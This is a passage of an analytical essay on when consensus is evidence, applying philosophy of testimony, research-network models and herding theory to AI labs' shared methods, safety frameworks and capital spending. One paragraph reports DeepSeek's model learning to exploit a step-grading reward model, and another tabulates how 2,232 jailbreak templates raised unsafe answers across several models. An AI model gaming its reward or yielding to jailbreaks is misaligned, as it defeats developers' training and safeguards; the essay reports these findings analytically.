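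Suppose a mathematician's announced proofs are correct 70% of the time, so the odds that a new one is correct are 7 to 3. A reader who repeats the abstract would do so whether or not the proof was sound, so even a thousand readers like him leave the odds at 7 to 3. A reviewer who approves every sound proof and one in five flawed ones is five times as likely to approve a sound proof as a flawed one. Her approval therefore raises the odds to 35 to 3, or a probability of 92%. She may depend on the mathematician for the theorem as completely as the reader does, but her approval is still evidence because she would have rejected most flawed proofs.

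Goldman accepts this. He allows that a follower's agreement counts if she considered objections that the leader had missed and found answers to them. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey, whose 2013 argument Barnett describes, goes further and rejects the general principle that wholly dependent opinions add nothing. She separates people who rely on a source autonomously, checking its reliability and watching for contrary evidence, from people who merely parrot it. She argues that autonomous followers add evidence, and that those who parrot it don't because they are irrational and so not the intellectual equals of the people they copy. On her account, no special rule about dependence is needed.

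Barnett replies with a case in which everyone is rational and nobody copies. Millions of people judge the sex of a chick by its strut. The method is right 90% of the time and, for the sake of argument, nobody can misapply it. All of them say that a certain chick is male. Even if they discovered the method separately and never met, their verdict is worth no more than one person's, and an observer should be 90% sure that the chick is male. If one other person uses a different and equally reliable method and says female, the observer should think male and female equally likely. Lackey's account of parrots can't explain this, because nobody in the example parrots anyone else.

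David Coady, in *When experts disagree* (2006), makes a different argument against Goldman's principle. Followers who can't judge a claim may still be good at judging whom to trust, an ability he calls meta-expertise. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, repeat his example that people who believe a weather forecast may be bad meteorologists but good judges of meteorologists. Alexandra (2014), in a review of Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, finds the argument persuasive and applies it to climate change. Even if most climate scientists relied on the work of a few colleagues, their choice of whom to rely on would give a layperson reason to side with them.

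The following example shows how much of this is compatible with Goldman's proof. Suppose an outsider thinks a weather forecaster is equally likely to be an expert, who is right 90% of the time, or a guesser, who is right half the time. The odds that the forecast is right are then about 2.3 to 1. Now suppose the forecast is endorsed by a follower who knows nothing about the weather but accepts 90% of experts and only 20% of guessers. His endorsement makes it 82% likely that the forecaster is an expert, which raises the odds on the forecast to about 4.8 to 1. If a second follower, who judges forecasters equally well and independently of the first, also endorses it, the odds rise to about 7.4 to 1.

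Coady is therefore right that people who defer can add evidence. But by Goldman's own test this follower is not a non-discriminating reflector. Given what the outsider knows, he is 65% likely to endorse a correct forecast and only 32% likely to endorse a mistaken one, because mistaken forecasts come more often from impostors. The dispute depends largely on what the outsider already knows. Once she is sure that the forecaster is an expert, further followers add nothing. Followers can never raise the odds above 9 to 1, which is what a known expert's word gives her. People with independent evidence about the weather could.

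On Barnett's account, one opinion depends completely on another if you could have predicted the first with certainty from the second, without using what the first person actually concluded. A reviewer who checks a proof but has never been known to reject one therefore adds no more than someone who read only the abstract, however hard she works. When a follower has vetted his source, you learn from his agreement that the source passed. If you already knew that, his agreement adds nothing.

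An expert's answer can be unpredictable and still add no evidence. In another of Barnett's examples, Chad rolls a die before answering a logic problem. He copies Beth's answer unless he rolls a six, in which case he gives the opposite. He is fairly reliable, and nobody can predict his answer with certainty, but someone who already knows Beth's answer learns from his only whether he rolled a six. A person can also depend on a group without depending on any one member. Someone who asks three reliable friends and adopts the majority answer may be right more often than any of them, but that answer adds nothing for an outsider who has already heard all three.

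The same reasoning applies to several reviewers. If two reviewers approve every correct proof and each independently miss one flawed proof in five, their joint approval multiplies the odds that a proof is correct by 25. If both skip the same difficult lemma, the second approval adds nothing. Additional sound reviewers can therefore add a lot of evidence while they bring different checks, but very little once they repeat the same ones.

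### When sharing everything stops the search

In all these examples the evidence exists before anyone sees what others think. In research, people's opinions also decide what evidence they collect next. The philosopher Kevin Zollman modeled this in papers published in 2007 and 2010. His researchers choose between an old treatment, whose success rate they know, and a new one that is slightly better, though they can't be sure of it. Each researcher gives a batch of patients the treatment she thinks is better, then uses Bayes' rule to update her opinion on her own results and those of her contacts. Nobody hides results or copies blindly, but once everyone thinks the old treatment is better, nobody tries the new one again and the mistake becomes permanent.

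Suppose an old treatment works half the time, a new one works 55% of the time, and researchers test the new one on batches of ten patients. About one batch in four will have fewer than five successes, making the new treatment look worse. If everyone sees every result, a few unlucky early batches can lead the whole community to abandon it. If each researcher hears from only two neighbours, some will miss the bad news and go on testing, and their later results may persuade the others to return to the new treatment. Zollman found that groups arranged in such a ring settled on the better treatment more often than groups in which everyone was in contact, but took longer to do so. His historical example was stomach ulcers. A large study in 1954 failed to find bacteria living in the stomach, and researchers largely dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers until the 1980s, when Barry Marshall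 and Robin Warren showed that it was right.

Zollman also found that a fully connected group keeps testing both treatments for long enough if its researchers start with strong and differing convictions. But if such researchers also have little contact with each other, the group may take far too long to agree.

Later modellers have narrowed the result. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor reran the model in 2017 under a wider range of conditions and found that sparse contact helps only when the problem is hard, with few researchers, small batches of data and two nearly equal options. With more data or a clearer difference, communities that share everything are about as reliable and much quicker. Daniel Frey and Dunja Šešelja varied other assumptions, such as how readily researchers drop a project, and also found that the advantage was not general. The models therefore don't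 support a broad rule against communication, but they give an outsider reason to ask whether anyone is still testing the option the field rejected, and how much data the field had when it rejected it.

### When shared knowledge is the best explanation

An outsider will rarely have good figures for accuracy, correlation or the amount of testing. Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, proposes a test that doesn't need them. He asks when shared knowledge explains a consensus better than luck, a common bias or a decision to present a united front. Experts do sometimes decide to look united. In 1956, for example, a US National Academy of Sciences report on the effects of atomic radiation concealed serious disagreement among the geneticists who wrote it. The geneticists feared that if they looked divided, physicists would claim authority over radiation safety, and they doubted that the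 public could cope with uncertainty.

Miller sets three conditions, each of which a consensus can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Social calibration. The parties share standards of evidence, formal methods and basic assumptions about what they are studying, so that they are really agreeing about the same thing. Miller contrasts this with the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo, where, on one account, countries could agree because terms such as "reproductive rights" remained open to different readings.
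- Apparent consilience of evidence. Several different lines of evidence all seem to support the conclusion.
- Social diversity. The people who agree come from varied social backgrounds, so a bias common to one group is less likely to explain the agreement.

Calibration and diversity are in tension, which Miller tries to limit by requiring little common ground. Physicists who disagree about what quantum mechanics means can still share a consensus on its mathematics and predictions, but the consensus covers only those.

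He arrived at these conditions partly by criticising Goldman. He observes that people who argue with one another and divide up the work make their opinions causally dependent, but that a conclusion that has survived their criticism deserves more trust than one that each reached alone. This objection counts against requiring causal independence, but less against Goldman's formula, which gives weight to the agreement of anyone who would have objected if the claim had been false.

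The philosopher Aviezer Tucker proposed looking at groups instead of individuals. He argued that knowledge is the likely explanation for a consensus that is large and uncoerced, if no bias or interest is common to all its members. Miriam Solomon's work on the history of science led her to doubt this. She argues that different groups have often favoured the same theory for different bad reasons, such as ideology, pride or a taste for simplicity, while a rival theory had successes of its own. If that is common, a diverse membership is not enough and outsiders also have to look at the evidence, which is why Miller requires consilience as well.

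Miller's later book, *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge*, discusses a threshold proposed by the philosopher Peter Vickers. Vickers considers a scientific claim safe from future revision if at least 95% of a large, international and diverse scientific community accepts it, as with the claim that the earth has an iron core. He wants scientists kept away from the threshold, because if they set out to reach 95% they may get there by coercion or by suppressing dissent. Miller counts well-established textbook science among the easy cases, and warns that claims at the research frontier are too uncertain to count as knowledge. Expertise also doesn't automatically transfer from one field to another. In 2020 Israel's National Security Council formed a panel to advise on leaving the coronavirus lockdown, and most of its members were physicists who had never worked on health.

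## Why do AI labs make the same decisions?

Companies that train frontier AI models have often made similar decisions within months of one another. The table gives five cases.

| Decision | Who announced it, and when |
|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | Anthropic (September 2023), OpenAI (December 2023), Google DeepMind (May 2024), nine other companies by December 2025 |
| Releasing a reasoning model | OpenAI (September 2024), Alibaba (November 2024), Google (December 2024), DeepSeek and Moonshot AI (January 2025), xAI and Anthropic (February 2025) |
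| Releasing a command-line coding agent | Anthropic (February 2025), OpenAI (April 2025), Google (June 2025) |
| Loosening safety commitments | OpenAI (April 2025), Anthropic (February 2026) |
| Releasing a new top model within the same twelve days | OpenAI, Google and Anthropic (12–24 November 2025) |

Timing helps to separate the explanations, although companies may make a decision long before they announce it. A lab that started work before any rival had shown results can't have been copying those results. A lab that started after a rival's success knew that the method could work, and one that started after a rival had published its recipe could check the recipe. A lab's response to failure also helps to separate the explanations. A lab in a cascade would keep the method whatever its own trials showed, whereas a lab weighing evidence would drop the parts that failed. A lab in a race might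 adopt a method it doubted, and would slow down if its rivals slowed down.

### Reasoning models

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long chain of working before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced the first prominent one, o1. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems on average, while OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12%. OpenAI credited reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, for the improvement. The company published curves in which accuracy rose steadily with more training and more computing time per question. But it didn't explain how it set up the training, and it hid the model's raw working from users, partly for "competitive advantage".

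Rivals therefore learned that the method worked, but little about how to use it. People in a cascade learn less, because they see what others chose but not how it turned out. Suppose a lab thinks it 30% likely that reinforcement learning can produce strong reasoning. It runs a small trial that would fail 90% of the time if the method could not work and 60% if it could. The trial fails, and the lab's estimate drops to 22%. Then o1 appears, and the lab can be almost certain that something close to the method works. It can now attribute its own failure to a trial that was too small or badly designed, so it has a good reason to ignore that private signal and try again.

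Several labs were already working in this direction. In introducing its podcast *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, the venture firm Sequoia Capital said that a "holy grail" for many leading labs was to combine language models with reinforcement learning like that behind the Go program AlphaGo. According to DeepLearning.AI's article *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, Anthropic's models had been generating some reasoning hidden from users for months before o1, though OpenAI took the idea much further. In February 2024, seven months before o1, researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek published the training algorithm they later used for their own reasoning model.

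DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also describes a trial on a small mathematics model that Alibaba had released in August 2024. The version DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning solved 22.3% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's standard version. DeepSeek chose a model older than OpenAI's o1 so that the model could not have learned from o1's reasoning. The paper doesn't make clear whether DeepSeek also ran the trial before o1 came out. If it did, DeepSeek had its own evidence for reinforcement learning before it saw OpenAI's.

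The paper contained what OpenAI had withheld. For each question, the model in training writes 16 answers. A program compares each one with the known solution, or runs tests if the answer is computer code, and gives credit for being right and for using the required format. Each answer then gets a score:

(its credit − the average credit of the 16) / the standard deviation of the 16 credits

If four of the 16 answers are right and all use the required format, each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes answers like the right ones more likely, while limiting how much the model can change at each step. A base model trained this way, without any human examples of reasoning, went from solving 15.6% of the AIME problems to 77.9% over 10,400 steps. DeepSeek added further stages to make the model's reasoning readable, and let anyone download the finished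 model.

DeepSeek also reported its failures, which companies rarely do. Its first trials, on two small models, brought no meaningful improvement, and it succeeded only after moving to larger ones. It also tried and dropped two techniques. The first was process reward models, which grade each step of a model's reasoning. Hunter Lightman, one of the researchers who had developed them, was on the o1 team. DeepSeek found the steps hard to define and grade, and its model learned to exploit the grader. The second was Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaGo used to look ahead. It struggled because a sentence can continue in far more ways than a chess game can.

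A lab that was copying others without evidence would have had good reason to keep these two techniques, given who had used them. Moonshot AI released a reasoning model in the same week as R1 and reported that it had not used them either. Moonshot had no time to copy that decision from DeepSeek's paper, so the two reports are at least partly independent evidence.

Once the recipe was public, others could test it. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, from September 2025, quotes the computer scientist Huan Sun as saying that almost all that year's work on reinforcement learning in language models "might have been inspired by R1 one way or another". Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, said that other labs' attempts to replicate the recipe suggested it was good enough by itself. Science News'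 *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* quotes another reviewer, Subbarao Kambhampati, as saying that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand". Shared evidence is therefore the best explanation for the spread of the method after January 2025. In the few months between o1 and R1, its spread is better explained by a rival's visible success and ideas that were already common in the field.

Media reports in January 2025 said that researchers at OpenAI thought DeepSeek had copied more directly, by training R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told the *Nature* referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that its base model had learned from web pages, some of which contain AI-generated text. Sun found the denial as convincing as anything one would see in a publication. Tunstall couldn't be completely sure, but thought the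 replications suggested that such copying was unnecessary. If labs did train on each other's outputs, their models could share errors as well as methods.

Staff and suppliers also connect the labs. In mid-2025, Meta hired several people who had worked on o1. Even without taking documents, people who change employers remember which experiments failed, so their new employer may rely on some of the same evidence as the old one. Labs also depend on the same few chip makers. DeepSeek trained R1 mainly on Nvidia chips, although export rules had stopped Nvidia from selling that type to China. Methods that run well on widely used chips are cheaper for every lab, so labs may converge on them without learning from one another.

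### Coding agents and crowded release dates

A coding agent is a program in which a language model edits files, runs code and corrects its own errors. Anthropic released Claude Code, a command-line coding agent, in February 2025. OpenAI released its equivalent less than two months later, before anyone could know how well Claude Code would sell. OpenAI had probably started work before Claude Code's release, or found the product easy to build once its models were capable enough.

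The labs also had a common reason to build models that were good at code. Reinforcement learning needs a reliable way to check answers, and a program can test code automatically, as DeepSeek's did. Few essays or business plans can be checked like that. Labs that trained models this way would tend to get good coding models whatever their rivals were doing. They were also all competing for the same paying customers. No one outside the labs can use the release dates to separate these two causes.

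The companies that released large models within twelve days of each other in November 2025 can't have copied one another's models, because training takes months. They may, however, have moved launches forward to avoid looking outdated beside a rival. A shared calendar can also cluster releases. In *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence*, Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski (2026) describe a wave of releases around the Lunar New Year in 2026 as "culturally synchronized". They trace the habit to R1, whose release in January 2025 also set off a sharp fall in share prices. They argue that AI develops through long quiet periods broken by sudden change. This describes the pattern but doesn't explain it, because a race, a published discovery and the end of a cascade could all produce a sudden rush.

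### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a company's published policy for deciding when a model has become dangerous enough to need stronger protection. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic published the first framework that September. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, the company committed to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

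Anthropic wanted rivals to copy its policy, and called this a "race to the top". In a post about the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted "broadly similar frameworks" within a few months. OpenAI took three months and Google DeepMind took eight. Anthropic may well have influenced them, but it has an interest in claiming credit, and all three companies could have taken the idea from METR.

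Companies that adopted safety frameworks later had other reasons to do so. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments that they would evaluate their models for severe risks. Only three of them had already published detailed policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Four more companies joined the commitment later. By December 2025 twelve companies had a framework, while METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories without one, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. By that month California had also passed Senate Bill 53, which would require large developers to publish a framework from January 2026. A company that adopts a framework to keep a public promise or obey a law may have learned nothing from its rivals about whether frameworks work.

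All twelve frameworks describe protections for released models and include some form of accountability. Eleven cover the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Only eight set conditions for halting development, and seven commit the company to drawing out a model's full abilities during tests. This pattern is consistent with companies copying the form of a policy more readily than its most demanding promises, though some of the smaller companies may not expect to build a model dangerous enough to require a halt.

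They also leave out similar risks. Eleven of the twelve name biological or chemical threats, but METR's comparison lists loss of control or misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, for only Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI. The others' agreement is informative to an outsider if they judged that risk separately and found it small, but much less so if they started from the same template.

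### Why labs loosened their commitments

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework so that it could adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Ten months later, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the new policy's argument that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An Anthropic executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

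These arguments are about a payoff externality. Anthropic argued that pausing is worth less when others don't pause, not that its rivals' behaviour had taught it that pausing was unnecessary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two labs each get 3 if both keep a commitment and 1 if both drop it. If only one drops it, that lab gets 2 and the other gets 0. A lab that thinks its rival will keep the commitment with probability q expects 3q from keeping its own and 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q, from dropping it. It should keep the commitment only if q is above one half.

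In this example, one lab's retreat can cause another's by lowering q, even though nobody has learned anything new about the danger. The blogger thezvi raised the same worry in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asking why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't. If the payoff for being the only lab to drop the commitment were more than 3, each lab would drop it whatever it expected the other to do, and only a binding agreement or a law could hold them to it.

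Anthropic also gave other kinds of reasons in its post. The company had expected clear signs that a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, but found the evidence ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this was not enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models had appeared by the time it ended. Anthropic added that governments had been slow to act, and that no company could meet some of the strictest requirements alone.

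A company that wanted to loosen its policy for purely commercial reasons could give the same explanation, so its later behaviour would be better evidence. If competition was the real obstacle, Anthropic should be willing to restore the pause once a law or agreement also binds its rivals. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes this easier to check because it separates the measures the company will take regardless of what others do from those it recommends for the whole industry.

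### What firms do when they learn about their competitors

Nobody has run an experiment to test whether frontier labs follow each other, but economists have run such experiments on ordinary firms that buy and use AI. Random assignment matters because firms in the same market see the same news, so similar decisions alone would be weak evidence that they follow each other.

For *The Innovation Race*, Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025) added questions to a Bank of Italy survey and analysed the answers of about 3,080 firms. Each firm estimated how many similar firms used AI or robots. The researchers then told half of them, chosen at random, the share of firms of the same size and sector that had adopted these technologies or planned to by the end of 2024. Firms had underestimated this share by about 25 percentage points on average. Every firm then reported what it expected competitors to do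 by 2027 and what it planned to do itself.

The information raised the share of firms planning to use robots from 37.6% to 44.3%. When a firm expected one more percentage point of its competitors to adopt, its own chance of planning to use robots rose by 0.7 points. The estimated effects on plans to use AI were smaller, at 2.1 points for predictive AI and −0.2 for generative AI. Neither was distinguishable from zero, but the sample was too small to rule out increases of several points. Cullen and colleagues suggest that firms may hesitate to follow others in adopting a technology that many are still trying out.

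A larger international experiment did find an effect on planned AI investment. In *Innovation without borders*, Baumann, Cullen and colleagues surveyed 3,316 firms in twelve EU countries in late 2025. Half of the firms learned what share of similar firms had invested in AI, both in their own country and in Germany, France and Italy. These firms planned to devote 10.13% of their investment to AI over the next year, about a fifth more than the 8.33% planned by the other half. Each extra percentage point of domestic competitors that a firm expected to invest in AI raised its own planned AI share by 0.57 points. Expectations about foreign competitors had no significant effect.

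Both experiments measured intentions, which firms may not carry out. Menkhoff (2025), in *Belief Updating and AI Adoption*, followed German firms for longer. He gave randomly chosen firms information about AI's effects on productivity and about adoption in their industry. A year later, firms where the respondent had real authority over decisions were more likely to have adopted AI. Because the information also covered productivity, this result alone can't show how much of the adoption came from following competitors.

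Together, the experiments are good evidence that learning about competitors changes what firms plan, but the reason is less clear. A firm might adopt a technology because its competitors' choices suggest that it is useful, or because the firm fears falling behind. That fear should be weaker where a few firms dominate a market. In the European data, domestic competitors had a stronger effect in less concentrated markets, which points to fear of falling behind. In the Italian data, the effect on robots was if anything larger in more concentrated markets, which points to learning from competitors, but the difference was not statistically significant. The results also don't amount to a cascade, since most firms didn't abandon their own plans to match the crowd.

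The effect could be weaker or stronger among frontier labs than among these firms. Much of it came from correcting underestimates, and labs probably have fewer to correct because they watch each other's releases closely. But labs are also closer rivals, and they compete across borders, so they are unlikely to share these firms' weak response to foreign firms. OpenAI in the US and DeepSeek in China, for example, clearly affected each other's markets.

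### Labs that bet differently

The field is not a complete herd, because some well-informed people have seen what the leading labs are doing and chosen a different approach. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, had argued for years that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence. He left Meta, where he had been chief AI scientist, and founded AMI Labs to build world models, which are systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will change, including in response to actions.

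In the simple cascade model, one well-informed person who visibly declines to follow the others can make everyone reconsider. The larger labs did not change course when LeCun left, but that doesn't show that their agreement rests on good evidence. His objections were already public, so they learned little from his departure, and a lab trying to keep up with rivals has reason to continue even if it takes him seriously. His bet would influence other labs more if it produced results, because they could then learn from an outcome instead of an opinion.

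### Is it lucky that the labs are so similar?

Some people in online discussions of AI safety argue that the similarity among labs is fortunate. Nearly all the leading labs train the same kind of neural network on much the same internet text and turn it into a general-purpose assistant. Safety researchers can so study one design instead of a dozen, and what they find in one company's model has a good chance of applying to the others.

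Suppose each design has a 5% chance of being catastrophically dangerous. If four labs use the same design, the chance of a catastrophe is 5%. If they use four unrelated designs, the chance that at least one is dangerous is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%. This assumes that one dangerous design is enough to cause a catastrophe. If the other labs' systems could help contain one lab's failure, the danger would be all four failing together. The chance of that is 5% with one shared design and about six in a million with four unrelated ones.

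DeepSeek's safety tests give some idea of how far models share weaknesses. The company combined a set of risky questions with 2,232 jailbreak templates (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and compared the share of unsafe answers with and without the templates.

| Model (without any outside filter added by DeepSeek) | Unsafe answers to plain questions | Unsafe answers with jailbreaks |
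|---|---|---|
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct | 13.8% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.2% | 85.9% |

The same set of jailbreaks made every model less safe, although four different companies had built the models. Researchers and attackers who find a weakness in one model therefore know where to look in the others. But the size of the effect varied widely. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 are both reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning, yet the jailbreaks added 3 percentage points to o1's rate of unsafe answers and 61 to R1's. With DeepSeek's filter in place, R1's rate fell to 4.3%, mostly because the system refused 87% of the requests. DeepSeek used GPT-4o to judge the answers, so any systematic error in GPT-4o's judgments would affect every model's results.

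Similar labs may also miss the same things when they test their own models. If four labs report that a model passed its safety tests, and the errors in their tests have a correlation of 0.5, their reports provide about as much evidence as 1.6 independent reports. An outsider would learn more from a fifth lab that used a different kind of test than from one that used a similar test.

Labs that share a method can still differ on a detail that matters for safety. OpenAI wrote that it could not train o1's hidden reasoning to comply with its policies or to please users, because it hoped to monitor that reasoning for signs of manipulation. DeepSeek applied its safety reward to R1's whole response, including the reasoning, and used another reward to encourage the model to reason in one language. If researchers found that o1's reasoning was a reliable guide to what the model would do, they would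 have to test R1 separately before relying on its reasoning in the same way.

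## Is the AI investment boom a herd?

Labs can keep making the same bet only while funders pay for it, and the funders have agreed with one another at least as much as the labs have. The clearest sign is capital spending, the money companies put into lasting assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) totals this spending for the five US companies that build most of the data centres for AI: Amazon, Alphabet (Google's owner), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle.

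| Year | Capital spending by the five companies | Compared with US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | 0.6% |
| 2024 | $226 billion | 0.8% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | 2.4% |

The totals include things unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. But spending barely changed between 2022 and 2023, so AI probably accounts for most of the growth since 2023. For comparison, spending in the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s peaked at about 1.5% of GDP.

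Wachter and Wachter put 2026 spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at $690 billion. The companies have since reported that they expect to spend $720–740 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, up 84% from a year earlier.

Venture capital, which buys stakes in young private companies, has also moved towards AI. The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* puts AI's share of worldwide venture funding at 61% in 2025, or $258.7 billion, up from 30% in 2022. AI firms raised almost as much in 2021, $257.3 billion, but their share has roughly doubled since then because venture funding for everything else fell from more than $540 billion to about $168 billion.

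A few large deals account for much of this money. In 2025 the five biggest brought in nearly $63 billion, about a quarter of the total, while the median deal was worth $5 million. An outsider who judges investors' confidence by the dollar total is therefore mostly measuring the confidence of the few who can make very large investments.

### A race in which nobody is misled

Firms can spend too much even if no one misjudges the evidence. *The AI investment race* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, models the boom as a contest for a few dominant positions. A much simpler contest, with invented numbers, shows why the contestants overspend.

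Suppose five firms share a market. Their total revenue is 20 times the square root of their total spending, both in billions of dollars, and each firm's share of the revenue equals its share of the spending. If each firm spends $20 billion, together they spend $100 billion, take in $200 billion and make a joint profit of $100 billion, which is the most they can make.

Now one firm considers spending 1 more. Total revenue would rise by about 1, so the group would gain nothing. But the firm's share would rise from 20% to 20.8%, and its own revenue by about 1.8. The extra 0.8 would come from the other four firms, which can all make the same calculation. The firms stop adding only when their combined spending reaches 324. Revenue is then 360, and joint profit has fallen from 100 to 36.

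The race also leaves them less able to absorb bad news. If revenue were a fifth lower than expected, firms that had spent 100 would still make a profit of 60, but firms that had spent 324 would lose 36.

The firms overshoot more when demand is less elastic, meaning that lower prices attract fewer extra sales, because more of each firm's gain then comes from its rivals. In this example, doubling capacity raises revenue by 41%, and the race takes spending to 3.2 times the level that is best for the firms as a group. If customers responded more strongly to cheaper AI, so that doubling capacity raised revenue by 74%, spending would reach 2.5 times that level.

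Every firm in the example knows exactly how the market works. None has a private signal, so firms have nothing to learn from each other's choices and there is no cascade. The excess spending comes from a payoff externality, because each firm's spending reduces what its rivals' spending earns.

Rungcharoenkitkul's model adds timing, debt and financial links between firms. To get a head start, firms invest before they know how productive AI will be, and they finance part of the investment with debt and stakes in one another. If AI proves very productive, revenue sustains the boom. If it disappoints, firms that need cash have to sell specialised hardware quickly. The natural buyers are other AI firms, which are also short of cash, so hardware prices collapse, and the more lenders have lent, the more they lose. One firm's failure can then bring down others, especially if the financial links are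 concentrated in a few firms.

Rungcharoenkitkul bases the model's numbers on company accounts and disclosed deals, and estimates that the race pushes investment about 50% above the socially efficient level under conservative assumptions. If demand is less elastic, the estimate rises to about three times the efficient level.

The efficient level is hard to estimate because it should also count benefits that firms can't charge for. My simple contest ignores them, and if customers gained enough from cheap AI, even 324 might be too little. The estimate also depends on the premise that a few firms will take most of the market. The BIS's *Progress and peril* (2026) attributes the race partly to the "perception" that only a few firms will dominate. Firms in the model are right about that, but real firms might have picked up the belief from one another. In that case, a cascade could have helped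 to start the race, even though the race can now continue without one.

### What the spending reveals

Wachter and Wachter treat the same spending as evidence about AI. They use revealed preference, which means inferring what people believe from what they choose. If the companies aren't wasting money, they must think AI has become productive enough to repay the investment.

The calculation assumes that AI equipment lasts four years, so that a quarter of it wears out each year. The $155 billion spent in 2022 would then have maintained equipment worth $620 billion. From 2024 to 2027, Wachter and Wachter expect the five companies to spend $2,452 billion, including their own estimate for 2027. Suppose the companies enlarge their equipment to g times its old value in the first year and then maintain it for three more. Then, in billions of dollars:

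155 + 620(g − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × 620g = 2,452

This makes g about 2.7. In the model, the best amount of equipment grows in proportion to productivity, so the companies must believe that productivity in the AI sector has risen about 2.7-fold. That alone would add about 5% to GDP by 2030. If two more jumps of the same size followed, the gain would be 58%. By contrast, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimates, from the individual tasks that AI can do, a productivity gain of about 0.7% for the whole economy over ten years.

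Wachter and Wachter acknowledge two ways in which the spending could be misleading. Managers may be collectively too optimistic, as they were about fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s, or they may be competing for market shares that can't all materialise. To test the second possibility, they repeated the calculation for each company as though it expected to be the only survivor. The implied productivity gain was still high, ranging from 2.0-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle.

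I don't think this test removes the effect of the race. A company that expects its market share to grow from a fifth to half needs 2.5 times as much equipment even if the market doesn't grow. Its spending could reflect confidence about beating its rivals as much as confidence about AI.

Combining the two papers gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If the race has made spending 1.5 times what it would otherwise be, dividing the $2,452 billion by 1.5 lowers the implied productivity gain from 2.7-fold to 1.9-fold, which still means the companies have strong expectations for AI. If the race has tripled spending, the implied gain is only 1.2-fold, and most of what looked like confidence in the technology is rivalry.

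A company's spending is better evidence of what it privately knows if it would have spent the money even with no prospect of taking customers from rivals. Cloud companies do have private signals, since they can see their customers' usage and unfilled orders. Goswami (2026), in *The AI Investment Cycle*, reports that at the start of both 2024 and 2025 analysts expected the largest cloud companies to raise capital spending by about 20%, and that each time it rose by more than 50%. The companies knew something the analysts didn't, but it may have been their own plans for competing with each other.

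A data centre is good evidence of demand if an unrelated, solvent customer has rented its capacity for years in advance. It is weak evidence if a company builds it because a rival has announced more capacity, even if the rival's own orders are real. Total budgets include both kinds of spending. Amazon, Google and Meta all raised their forecasts for 2026 between January and July, which could reflect strong demand, rivalry or higher equipment prices. Supply delays can also change forecasts. In October, Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

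Goswami thinks a large firm should invest heavily whatever its rivals do, because overspending costs it only money while falling behind could destroy it. If executives reason this way, their budgets would hardly respond to modest changes in their opinion of AI, so outsiders could infer little about that opinion from the budgets.

### Fund managers who would rather be wrong together

Many investors in AI companies manage other people's money, and their clients judge them by results. Scharfstein and Stein's 1990 model of reputational herding shows how this can lead a manager to ignore her own information.

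In the model, nobody knows which managers are able, including the managers themselves. Suppose half of them are able. An able manager's private signal about an investment is right 80% of the time, and the others' signals are no better than chance. Able managers all receive the same signal because they are picking up the same facts. The first manager follows her signal and buys AI shares. The second has a bad signal, but he can infer that hers was good, so he thinks the shares are as likely to succeed as to fail. Clients later see how the shares did and who bought them. If they assume that each manager followed their own signal, Bayes' rule gives the probability they will assign to the second manager being able.

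| Second manager's choice | If the shares succeed | If the shares fail | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys too | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Stays out | 13% | 53% | 33% |

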